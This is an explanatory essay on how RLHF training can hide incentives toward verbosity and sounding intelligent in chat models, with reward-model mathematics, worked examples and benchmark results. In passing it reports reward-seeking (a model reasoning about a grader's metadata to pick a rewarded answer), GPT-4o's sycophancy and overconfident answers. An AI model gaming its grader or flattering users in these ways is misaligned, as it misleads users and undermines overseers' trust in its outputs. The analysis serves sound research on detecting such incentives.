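# Hidden incentives in language models, such as verbosity and sounding intelligent, and how to define and detect them

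## What a hidden incentive in a chat model would be

A hidden incentive in a chat model is a property of its training that favours some feature of its answers, even though neither the developer's specification nor the model, when asked, mentions that feature. Verbosity and sounding intelligent are two features that training is often suspected of favouring in this way. Users of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude complain that answers are too long and sound more certain or expert than their content warrants. These complaints describe the models' behaviour but don't show what causes it.

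*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives two answers to the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" The plain one is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The other makes the same three points in about forty words. It recommends jogging or cycling for at least half an hour a day and lists the benefits as "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality, muscular fortification through resistance training" and lower cortisol.

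A chat model might give the longer answer for several reasons. That answer may be better for some readers, since the half-hour figure is useful to anyone planning to start. The model may have learned from a great deal of similar prose. Such answers may have scored higher than plain ones during training. Or the model may have learned to impress whoever is judging it. More than one of these can be true, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers train chat models.

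### How developers train a chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, mostly from the web. At this stage the network continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, after pretraining only, is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about Jeb Bush, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

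The developer next fine-tunes the network on prompts paired with good answers. The network learns to predict these answers just as it learned to predict web text, and in doing so it learns the question-and-answer format and the style of the examples. A model can therefore become long-winded by imitation, before anyone has compared two answers. From this point on it helps to call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The base policy is the model before the training stage being studied.

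Preference data come next. Human or AI raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, used comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert. Companies still collect such choices from people. For example, crowd workers do "preference selection" for Anthropic, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

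From these records the developer trains a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt x and a response y into a single number, r(x, y). The training relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It ties the chance that a rater picks one response over another to the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

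Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

Suppose raters pick the longer exercise answer 55 times in 100 (an invented figure). Bradley-Terry training would then fit a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, between the longer and shorter answers. This can happen even if no rater likes long answers much, because the data record which answer won each comparison but not by how much. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the data are complete and each response can take any score, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count, and it favours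 whatever most people mildly accept.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy π has moved from the base policy, and the minus sign means that moving further lowers the objective. β sets the optimisation pressure. A larger β weakens the penalty and lets training push harder toward high scores. Halpern and colleagues write the objective this way, but Lambert multiplies the penalty by β, so a larger β in his version means less pressure.

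Developers include the penalty because a reward model only approximates what people want. If training optimizes the reward model's score too strongly, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. In *Lecture 9* of a course on the subject, Lambert lists "verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful" among the signs of this problem.

If training reaches the best possible policy for this objective, that policy has a simple form:

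$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

With β at 10, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the longer exercise answer by e², or about 7.4. If the base policy produced that answer rather than the plain one 20% of the time, the trained policy would produce it about 65% of the time. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong one in the model. The same expression also leads to a covariance formula for how much training increases any feature.

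Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the reward model with a test, such as whether a mathematical result is right or a program passes its unit tests, so raters' tastes don't directly affect the reward. Answers often grow longer under this training too, but Lambert links that growth to better performance, whereas early RLHF lengthened answers for marginal gains in preference rankings.

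### Incentive, habit and aim

Saying that a model "has an incentive" to be verbose can mean that there is an incentive, a habit or an aim. Strictly, an incentive is a property of the training signal, which scores responses with some feature higher than equally good responses without it. A habit is a model's learned tendency to show the feature regardless of what the feature achieves. An aim is a model's learned tendency to bring about a result, so a model with an aim changes its methods when circumstances change.

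The definition of an incentive needs the words "equally good" because a longer answer can be more useful. Lambert observes that average users prefer longer, complete answers because these read as more thorough, helpful and trustworthy, and sometimes they are. If the half-hour figure makes the long exercise answer more useful, a higher score may reward that usefulness rather than the length.

Now suppose the two answers are equally useful and the long one still scores 0.2 higher. That gap is an incentive, even if no policy has ever trained on it. When a policy does train on it, each update makes the words in high-scoring responses more likely in similar contexts. This is enough to produce a model that uses "muscular fortification", even if the model has no concept of a rater and doesn't expect the phrase to achieve anything.

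OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case of a hidden incentive. The company's models began putting goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI had been rewarding a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Staff compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score outputs with those words higher. Goblin mentions also increased in responses where that reward had never applied, and many appeared in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

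These figures are good evidence of both the incentive and the habit. The evidence that the incentive caused the habit is a little weaker. It is mainly that mentions of goblins rose together during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, so its fix can't separate the effects of the two changes. None of this requires assuming that the model was trying to achieve something by mentioning goblins.

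*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what an aim looks like. A model partway through training was asked for a random odd number, but a stray-looking block of metadata indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and returned 4. One transcript is weak evidence of a general tendency, and Højmark and colleagues consider such written reasoning a poor basis for measurement.

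A habit and an aim can produce identical output in familiar conditions. Højmark and colleagues cite the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin, but nobody could tell until the coin was moved. Tests that separate habit from aim in chat models rely on similar changes in conditions.

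It is disputed whether RLHF is likely to produce aims at all. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that reinforcement learning selects whatever patterns inside a model lead to rewarded behaviour, so rote patterns and a deliberate pursuit of reward can do equally well. One argument for expecting aims is that a model keeps meeting tasks for which it has no ready habit. On those tasks, a general tendency to work out what will score well beats a collection of narrow habits, so training strengthens it. However, developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one learned pattern for each would suffice. Ordinary chat seems to fit this case fairly well, since a habit of writing at length could be enough to score well where the same reward model scores nearly every prompt. The essay also treats the difference between rote and goal-directed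 behaviour as one of degree, which is a fair objection to any sharp line, so the practical question is how much a behaviour changes when the reward for it changes.

### Hidden from whom

A developer can build a reward without knowing what it favours. OpenAI meant to encourage playfulness but "unknowingly" gave high scores to creature metaphors. It had a similar problem with its GPT-4o update of April 2025. After OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the model began to validate nearly anything, including one user's feeling that they were both a god and a prophet. According to Lambert, offline benchmarks looked good and testers in live comparisons preferred the update. Expert testers thought it "felt off", but no deployment test tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after release.

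Users know less than developers do. Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so an outsider usually has no reward model to examine. A user can in principle see a habit, but someone reading one answer has no plainer version to compare it with. Misplaced confidence is harder to spot. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, and a reader would see only the confidence. The company also found the model's responses longer than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. Both complaints therefore have some basis in a model from July 2026, though neither finding identifies an incentive. An aim is the hardest for a user to see, because a helpful answer and an answer meant to please a grader may be identical.

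A model can fail to mention an incentive, habit or aim without concealing it. RLHF changes the policy's probabilities without giving it a description of the reward model, so the model can at best guess at the incentive from what it has learned about AI training in general. A habit may have no reason behind it for the model to report. As for aims, Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without stating them, and that its written reasoning often fails to match its final action. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 often says it cannot introspect reliably.

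### The order of tests

"Sounding intelligent" is too vague to test directly, but it can be measured as three features: stated confidence, technical vocabulary, and polish or structure, each beyond what the content warrants. For these, as for length, a researcher who does not first measure the feature may try to explain an excess that does not exist, and one who does not then examine the reward may mistake imitation of the fine-tuning examples for an effect of RLHF. Even strong evidence of an incentive does not show that the model aims to produce the feature, which requires separate evidence.

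| Test | Claim it could establish |
|---|---|
| Define the feature and the suspected incentive exactly | The suspicion is specific enough to be wrong |
| Measure the feature against what each question needs | The model shows it to excess |
| Give human raters pairs of answers that differ only in the feature | Raters favour it at equal quality |
| Score the same kind of pairs with the reward model | The training signal contains the incentive |
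| Compare policies before and after training on that reward | Training on the reward produced the behaviour |
| Change what the feature achieves and watch the response | The tendency is a habit, or an aim |
| Ask the model about its tendencies | Its own account includes them, or leaves them out |
| Audit its behaviour and internal activity | It has an objective that it does not admit |
| Remove the incentive and measure again | The incentive was sustaining the behaviour, and no other feature has taken its place |

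## How to state a suspected incentive as a formula

To check the claim that "the reward favours long-winded answers", we have to define "long-winded" and choose which answers to compare. Writing the claim as a formula forces us to do both. It also lets us predict how far training on the reward would change the model.

### Turning a feature into a number

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a function, written here as g(x, y), that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number describing an interpretable surface property of the response. For length, g could be the number of tokens, or 1 for a response of more than 150 words and 0 otherwise. For stated confidence, g could be minus the number of hedges (such as "probably") per hundred words. The function takes the prompt as well as the response because 150 words is far too many for naming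 a capital city but may be too few for explaining a tax return.

The choice of g is part of the claim, because a reward can be higher for responses with bulleted lists without depending on word count. A researcher who tries fifty counts and keeps the one that tracks the score best will probably find something by chance, so it is safer to choose g before looking at any scores.

With g fixed, the incentive is a gap in score. Take two responses to one prompt, y₁ with the feature and y₀ without it, and let q stand for quality:

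$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\;\big|\; q(x,y_1) = q(x,y_0)\,\big]$$

The reward contains an incentive for the feature if Δ is above zero. Quality, q, is hard to define and measure. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. This is one way to define "equally good" precisely. They also point out that preference data alone cannot fully determine which features are spurious, because many different reward functions fit the same comparisons. Evidence about quality has to come from other sources, such as checked facts or pairs of answers that make the same points.

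A formula like this can be written before there is any evidence for it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses the same kind of mathematics to state the hypothesis that raters who work under distressing conditions start to prefer different answers. If the strain shifts many raters' preferences in the same direction, collecting more of their choices does not average out the shift, and the reward model can learn it. The paper has not found that this happens, but it offers predictions that an audit could test. A suspicion about verbosity also needs at least a formula and testable predictions before anyone argues about it.

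### How training changes the average of a feature

A gap in the reward is not yet a change in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how one leads to the other. They start from the formula for the best possible policy, in which each response's base probability gets a weight of e^{βr}. To make the new probabilities add up to 1, they divide by a normaliser, the average weight across the base policy's responses to the prompt:

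$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big]$$

The trained policy's average for any feature is then a weighted average over the base policy's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[g\,e^{\beta r}\big]}{Z}$$

To get the change, subtract the base policy's own average and put both terms over Z:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[g\,e^{\beta r}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

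The numerator of the middle expression is the covariance of g and e^{βr}, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. So training increases a feature on a prompt exactly when, among the base policy's responses to that prompt, those with more of the feature tend to have larger weights. Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, with g marking whether an answer agrees with a user's false belief. The theorem holds for any bounded feature, including length, because developers cap the number of tokens in a response.

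When β is small, e^{βr} is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1, so the formula simplifies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] \approx \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,r)$$

Suppose a share p of the base policy's responses have a yes-or-no feature. This covariance is then p(1 − p) times the difference in average score between responses with the feature and responses without it. Under weak pressure, the feature becomes more common if responses with it score higher on average, and less common if they score lower.

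A reward model can also influence answers without any training of the policy. In best-of-N selection, a system draws N responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than y. If no two responses tie, the change is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best of }N}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big)$$

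This formula depends only on the ranking of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten would not change best-of-N selection, but in RLHF it would have the same effect as multiplying β by ten.

### A worked example

In an invented example, the base policy answers the exercise question with a long answer with probability 0.3 and an equally good short answer with probability 0.7. Raters who see both pick the long one 62% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the long answer's score is therefore higher by ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. Only differences between scores matter, so let the short answer score 0 and the long one 0.5. Let g be 1 for the long answer and 0 for the short one.

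At β = 2, the long answer gets a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.718 and the short one gets a weight of 1. The normaliser is 0.3 × 2.718 + 0.7 ≈ 1.5155, and the long answer contributes 0.8155 of that. The trained policy therefore writes the long answer with probability 0.8155 / 1.5155 ≈ 0.538, or about 54% of the time.

The theorem gives the same figure. The average of g × e^{βr} under the base policy is 0.8155, and the product of the two separate averages is 0.3 × 1.5155, or 0.4547, so the covariance is about 0.361. Dividing by 1.5155 gives a rise of 0.238, and 0.3 + 0.238 is 0.538. The small-β version gives a rise of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, or a share of 51%, which is close enough for most purposes.

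It does not stay close, as the next two rows of this table show:

| β, or N | Long answers after training at β | Small-β estimate | Long answers with best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 51% | 51% |
| 4 | 76% | 72% | 76% |
| 8 | 96% | 114% | 94% |

At β = 8 the exact formula gives 96%, while the approximation gives an impossible 114%. The best-of-N column comes from simple counting, since the selection returns a short answer only when all N draws are short, which has probability 0.7 to the power N. (The example is full of ties, so the best-of-N theorem applies only after adding a tiny random amount to each score. It then gives the same figures.)

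Training and best-of-N match closely here only because the gap happens to be 0.5. If it were 0.05, training at β = 8 would produce only 39% long answers, but best-of-8 would still produce 94%. Actual scores also vary within each group, so some short answers outscore some long ones, which makes best-of-N's selection for long answers a good deal weaker.

The base policy matters as much as the gap. If it never writes the long answer, the covariance is zero and no amount of optimisation will produce it. If it writes the long answer 1% of the time, training at β = 8 raises the share to 36%. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that optimisation amplifies a bias but does not create it. The fine-tuning stage can therefore contribute even where imitation alone isn't enough to make a model long-winded, because a few wordy examples supply the responses that a biased reward then makes more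 common.

### Where the formula can mislead

A positive covariance does not prove an incentive. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to accurate answers and 0 to inaccurate ones, and ignores length. If 80% of long answers and 30% of short ones are accurate, long answers score 0.5 higher on average, as in the worked example. Training at β = 2 would then raise the share of long answers from 30% to 47%, because long answers are more often accurate. Δ would be zero, since it compares answers of equal quality. The covariance is therefore useful for predicting behaviour, but Δ is needed to tell whether the reward model rewards the feature itself.

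The direction of the change can also depend on β. Suppose every long answer still scores 0.5, but one short answer in fifty scores 2 and the other short ones score 0. Long answers still have a much higher average score, and their share rises from 30% to 36% at β = 2. At β = 4 it falls to 5%, because the weight e^{βr} grows so fast that the few high-scoring short answers outweigh everything else. Shapira and colleagues give a general example of this kind. The gap in average scores is therefore a reliable guide to the direction only when β is small, and a researcher who expects a large β needs to look at the highest scores in each group.

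"Raters usually prefer long answers" and "the reward model scores long answers higher on average" are also separate claims, even if the reward model fits the raters perfectly. Bradley-Terry training converts each win rate into log-odds, which become very large in magnitude for lopsided results. Suppose nine in ten long answers beat short ones 62% of the time, and the tenth rambles and loses 199 times in 200. Long answers then win about 56% of all comparisons, but their average score is about 0.09 lower than that of short answers.

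The theorem from Shapira and colleagues also assumes a reward model with unlimited data and a fully optimized policy, which developers don't have in practice. Lamparth and colleagues ran RLHF on a small Llama model with a penalty weight of 0.02, which is β = 50 here. At the optimum, a score gap of 0.5 would multiply the odds of a long answer by e²⁵, or about 72 billion, but their run lasted only 600 steps. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling the gaps between scores doubles the effective pressure. The formula is therefore better evidence of the direction in which a feature will move than of how far it will move.

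Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with three public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then applied best-of-N selection to responses from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher on average and decreased on those where correcting responses had.

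Selecting by a score will favour whatever scores well, so this result is less impressive than it may sound. The new finding is that a gap measured on one model's responses predicted the direction for another's. Shapira and colleagues also compared one model before and after RLHF and found more sycophancy afterwards, but comparing a single pair over all the prompts doesn't test the prediction about sign. They acknowledge a limitation that is directly relevant to sounding intelligent. They did not control for length or emotional tone, and the reward models may have scored the agreeing responses higher for their assertive style as well as for the agreement.

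### Incentives in a causal diagram

The covariance formula needs a reward model to score responses and a base policy to sample them from. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines incentives using only a causal influence diagram, a network of arrows, with no loops, that shows what causes what. A decision node stands for what the agent chooses, a utility node for what it tries to maximise, and all other nodes for facts about the environment. An arrow from a fact to the decision node means the agent knows that fact when it chooses.

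For a chat model in RLHF, the decision is the response and the utility is the score. An arrow runs from the prompt to the response. From the response, one arrow runs to its length and another to its content, and both of these have arrows to the score. The prompt has an arrow to the score too, since the reward model reads it. Length therefore sits on a path of its own:

response → length → score

Everitt and colleagues say that there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for all optimal policies π* and some alternative decision d,

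$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\big[U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\big[U\mid \mathrm{pa}\big]$$

U is the utility, and pa is what the agent observes, which here is the prompt. X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d. U with the subscript X_d is the utility when X takes that value but everything else follows from the agent's actual choice. Suppose X is length and an optimal policy writes the long exercise answer, and let d be the short one. The left side is then the score that the content of the long answer would get at the length of the short one. If it differs from the actual score, the response earns its score partly through its length, which is why the incentive is called instrumental. An evaluator can try to observe this difference with a counterfactual pair, two answers that differ as nearly as possible only in length.

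Everitt and colleagues also prove a simple test that needs no numbers. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. Without such a path, the decision cannot affect the utility through X, so the two sides of the definition are equal. If there is such a path, one can always choose relationships between the variables that make the two sides differ, which the proof does by having each variable on the path copy the one before it.

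This criterion is far too broad for deciding whether a chat model has an incentive to be verbose. A reward model reads the whole response, so there is a path to the score through length, accuracy, the number of commas and the word "muscular", and the criterion flags them all. "Admits" means only that the arrows allow an incentive. The definition also doesn't distinguish an incentive to write more from an incentive to write less, since a penalty on length makes the two sides unequal just as a bonus does.

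The size of the effect doesn't matter either. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot compare the strength of different incentives. If the long answer scored 0.001 higher rather than 0.5, an agent that only maximized the score would still write it every time, and the diagram would look the same. By contrast, the RLHF policy in the worked example would go from 30% long answers to about 30.04% at β = 2. The definition concerns optimal policies, and *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) states the assumption that the agent is "smart enough" to do whatever helps it attain its goals. A policy that has trained for a few hundred steps under a penalty for changing may be far from optimal.

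The diagram is much more useful for showing that an incentive is missing. Suppose we suspect that a chat model learns to impress its raters. In a standard RLHF run, the raters finish before the policy writes anything, and the reward model stays fixed. No arrow runs from the response to a rater's impression, so the policy has no instrumental control incentive on that impression during the run. Everitt and colleagues recommend this arrangement for a system that picks posts for a social media user. If the developer rewards actual clicks, a path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the reward, and the system may gain by making those opinions more extreme. If the developer instead rewards the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, the path disappears.

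However, the missing path gives little reassurance about verbosity and sounding intelligent. Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. Here, the reward model still scores the features of the text that impressed past raters, so a policy trained on those scores can end up writing just what it would have written to impress a rater. The diagram does rule out an advantage from affecting a particular rater in some way the reward model has not learned. That advantage returns if the developer collects new ratings of the policy's own answers and trains on them, or uses live feedback, as OpenAI did with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down for GPT-4o.

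### Incentives that a learner ignores

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an incentive for a behaviour as present to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance, and as hidden when the learner behaves as if the incentive were not present. More exactly, the incentive is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

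An incentive is hidden in Krueger's sense when the model's behaviour doesn't follow it, and in the everyday sense when neither the developer nor the model mentions it. OpenAI's reward for goblin metaphors was hidden only in the everyday sense, because the models' behaviour followed it. For the base policy that never writes long answers, an incentive could be hidden only in Krueger's sense. Its reward model could have a documented preference for length, and the policy would behave as if there were none until new fine-tuning examples made long answers possible.

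Krueger and colleagues studied learners that can improve their scores by changing the data they later receive, such as a recommender that makes its users more predictable. They built small tests in which this was possible but unwanted. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. The training algorithm counts only the current round, so the agent should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

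The researchers then added population-based training, a method that trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. Many of the agents learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement, even though the reward had not changed. One reason is that replacement can depend on performance over more than one round, which favours agents that are benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. In another test, the same change in training led a predictor that should have guessed zero to guess too high, which made its later task easier.

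Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, can have the same effect without a population or a selection step. It settled on cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates just after cooperating, when rewards are high anyway, so the algorithm overestimates the value of cooperating. This result is more fragile, because Krueger and colleagues had to give the agent a particular starting state and an artificial first memory. Without these, the agent always defected.

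These agents are tiny (the policy in the prisoner's dilemma has one adjustable number), so the tests can't show how often anything similar happens in language models. But they do show that an audit of the reward alone can miss a change in incentives. For example, a developer might train a chat model on scores for single answers, then keep whichever version users come back to most. That choice selects over a longer period, and could favour a tendency that training on the scores never strengthened. A suspected incentive should therefore come with a description of the training procedure, including how the developer chooses between versions.

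### Removing one path to the reward

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentives again by moving learners between copies of the environment, which they call context swapping, so that a learner would not benefit from its own changes. In the small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its original level, with some exceptions. It did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had sped up the drift in users' interests.

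Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change the reward instead. They call parts of the environment "delicate" if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective rewards an agent only for the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. The developer estimates what value the delicate variable would have had under some default action, and computes the reward using that value.

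In the paper's simplest example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point. A short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person and earns 10. Under the path-specific objective, the developer calculates the reward as though the person were still on the path, where the short route earns nothing, so the agent takes the long route. If the person has fallen in by accident, however, the agent takes the short route. The objective gives the agent no incentive to push the person or to keep them where they are.

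Likewise, a length penalty gives a policy an incentive to write short answers. A path-specific objective would instead score each answer as though it had some default length, so the policy could still write at length when the content required it. The developer would need to know how the reward model would score the same content at a different length, which is the counterfactual-pair problem again.

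Farquhar and colleagues also tried their method on the news recommender. It slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningful harm to accuracy, while context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it later. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see, so removing an incentive may not remove the behaviour. The method also depends on a correct causal diagram. Beyond a single step, experiments generally cannot identify the effects the method needs, although a simulation can. In chat, the method seems better suited to a user's beliefs over a long conversation than to word counts, because a developer can at least say what word count would be excessive.

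### Which definition suits which claim

To check whether a reward favours long answers, a researcher can estimate Δ, the gap in reward between equally good answers of different lengths, without training a policy. To check whether training on this reward made a model long-winded, the researcher also needs the covariance between length and e^{βr}. The researcher should estimate this covariance on the base policy's own responses, since a reward gap between two answers that the policy would never write has no effect on the policy.

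A diagram suits concerns that a system could score better by a particular route, such as changing what its users believe. It can rule out such a route before training, but it cannot show that verbosity matters more than punctuation. Krueger's terms are for claims about what would happen under a different training procedure, where an incentive that has had no effect so far might start to affect the model.

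The claim that a model writes at length in order to seem clever is about the model's aim, which none of these definitions captures. An instrumental control incentive comes closest, but it describes what an optimal policy could gain, and a real policy can produce the same text from a learned habit. The claim needs evidence about the policy itself, such as tests that change what length achieves, measures of goal-directedness, or inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the behaviour.

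## How to measure long-windedness and sounding intelligent

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the average length of models' answers to benchmark questions was growing about 2.2-fold a year, and about fivefold for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites these figures in arguing that models should write less. But longer answers are not necessarily long-winded, since a model that can attempt harder problems may need more space for them. To measure long-windedness, we have to compare each answer with what its question required.

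### Excess over a minimal answer

This comparison is easiest for questions that obviously need only a short answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduces YapBench, a benchmark of 304 such prompts in English. Sixty are vague or empty messages, such as "help" or "42", for which the best reply is a brief acknowledgement or request for clarification. 126 are questions about a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*, and 118 are requests for one line of code or a single command.

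For each prompt, the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct and clear. They trimmed each one until any further cut would have spoiled it, and rewrote or dropped prompts whose minimal answer kept causing disagreement. A model M then gets this score on prompt i:

$$\text{YapScore}_i(M) = \max\{0,\; L_i(M) - B_i\}$$

L is the length of the model's reply and B is the length of the minimal answer. Both are in characters, because different models divide text into tokens differently. Neither count includes formatting marks or reasoning that the user never sees. In one worked example, the question is the freezing point of water in Celsius and the minimal answer is "0". A reply that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note about impurities and pressure has 147 characters, so it scores 147 − 1 = 146.

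Borisov and colleagues take the median score for each type of prompt, which stops a few enormous answers from dominating, and average the three medians into a YapIndex. They tested 76 models available by the end of 2025. These are some of the results, in excess characters:

| Model | Vague messages | Single facts | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
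| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 101 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 540 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

The evidence that models have become wordier over time is weak. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest index of all 76, but among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and index was only 0.21. That accounts for about 4% of the variation and could easily arise by chance in a sample this small. The index varies far more among models of about the same age than it does with release date.

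Excess length also depends heavily on the type of prompt. GPT-5 typically added fewer than 9 unnecessary characters when answering a factual question but more than 270 when replying to a vague message, while GPT-4o added the most when asked for one line of code. Given only "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams, molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and a baseball player's shirt number. Turning on reasoning had no consistent effect on the length of the visible answer, as it barely changed GPT-5.2's index, halved DeepSeek V3.2's and tripled Qwen-Plus's.

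These results are good evidence that many models write more than a simple question needs. They are weaker evidence about what users see, because the researchers queried the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat product normally supplies. The researchers also didn't check answers for correctness in the main results, though this probably matters little because the factual and coding prompts are easy. The minimal answer is partly a matter of judgement, since someone who asks for a command may welcome a sentence explaining it. YapBench has no prompts that call for long answers, so a model that is always too brief would score very well. Borisov and colleagues plan to add such prompts as a control. The published scores include no model released in 2026.

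### Comparing answers at equal length

Open-ended prompts, such as a request to plan a week in Lisbon, have no minimal sufficient answer. For these, researchers can instead estimate how much of a model's apparent quality comes from the length of its answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model.

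The original win rate was easy to manipulate. The baseline was itself a version of GPT-4 Turbo, so it scored 50% against its own answers. When Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise, its score fell to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the judge's choices between model m and baseline b on each instruction x:

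$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

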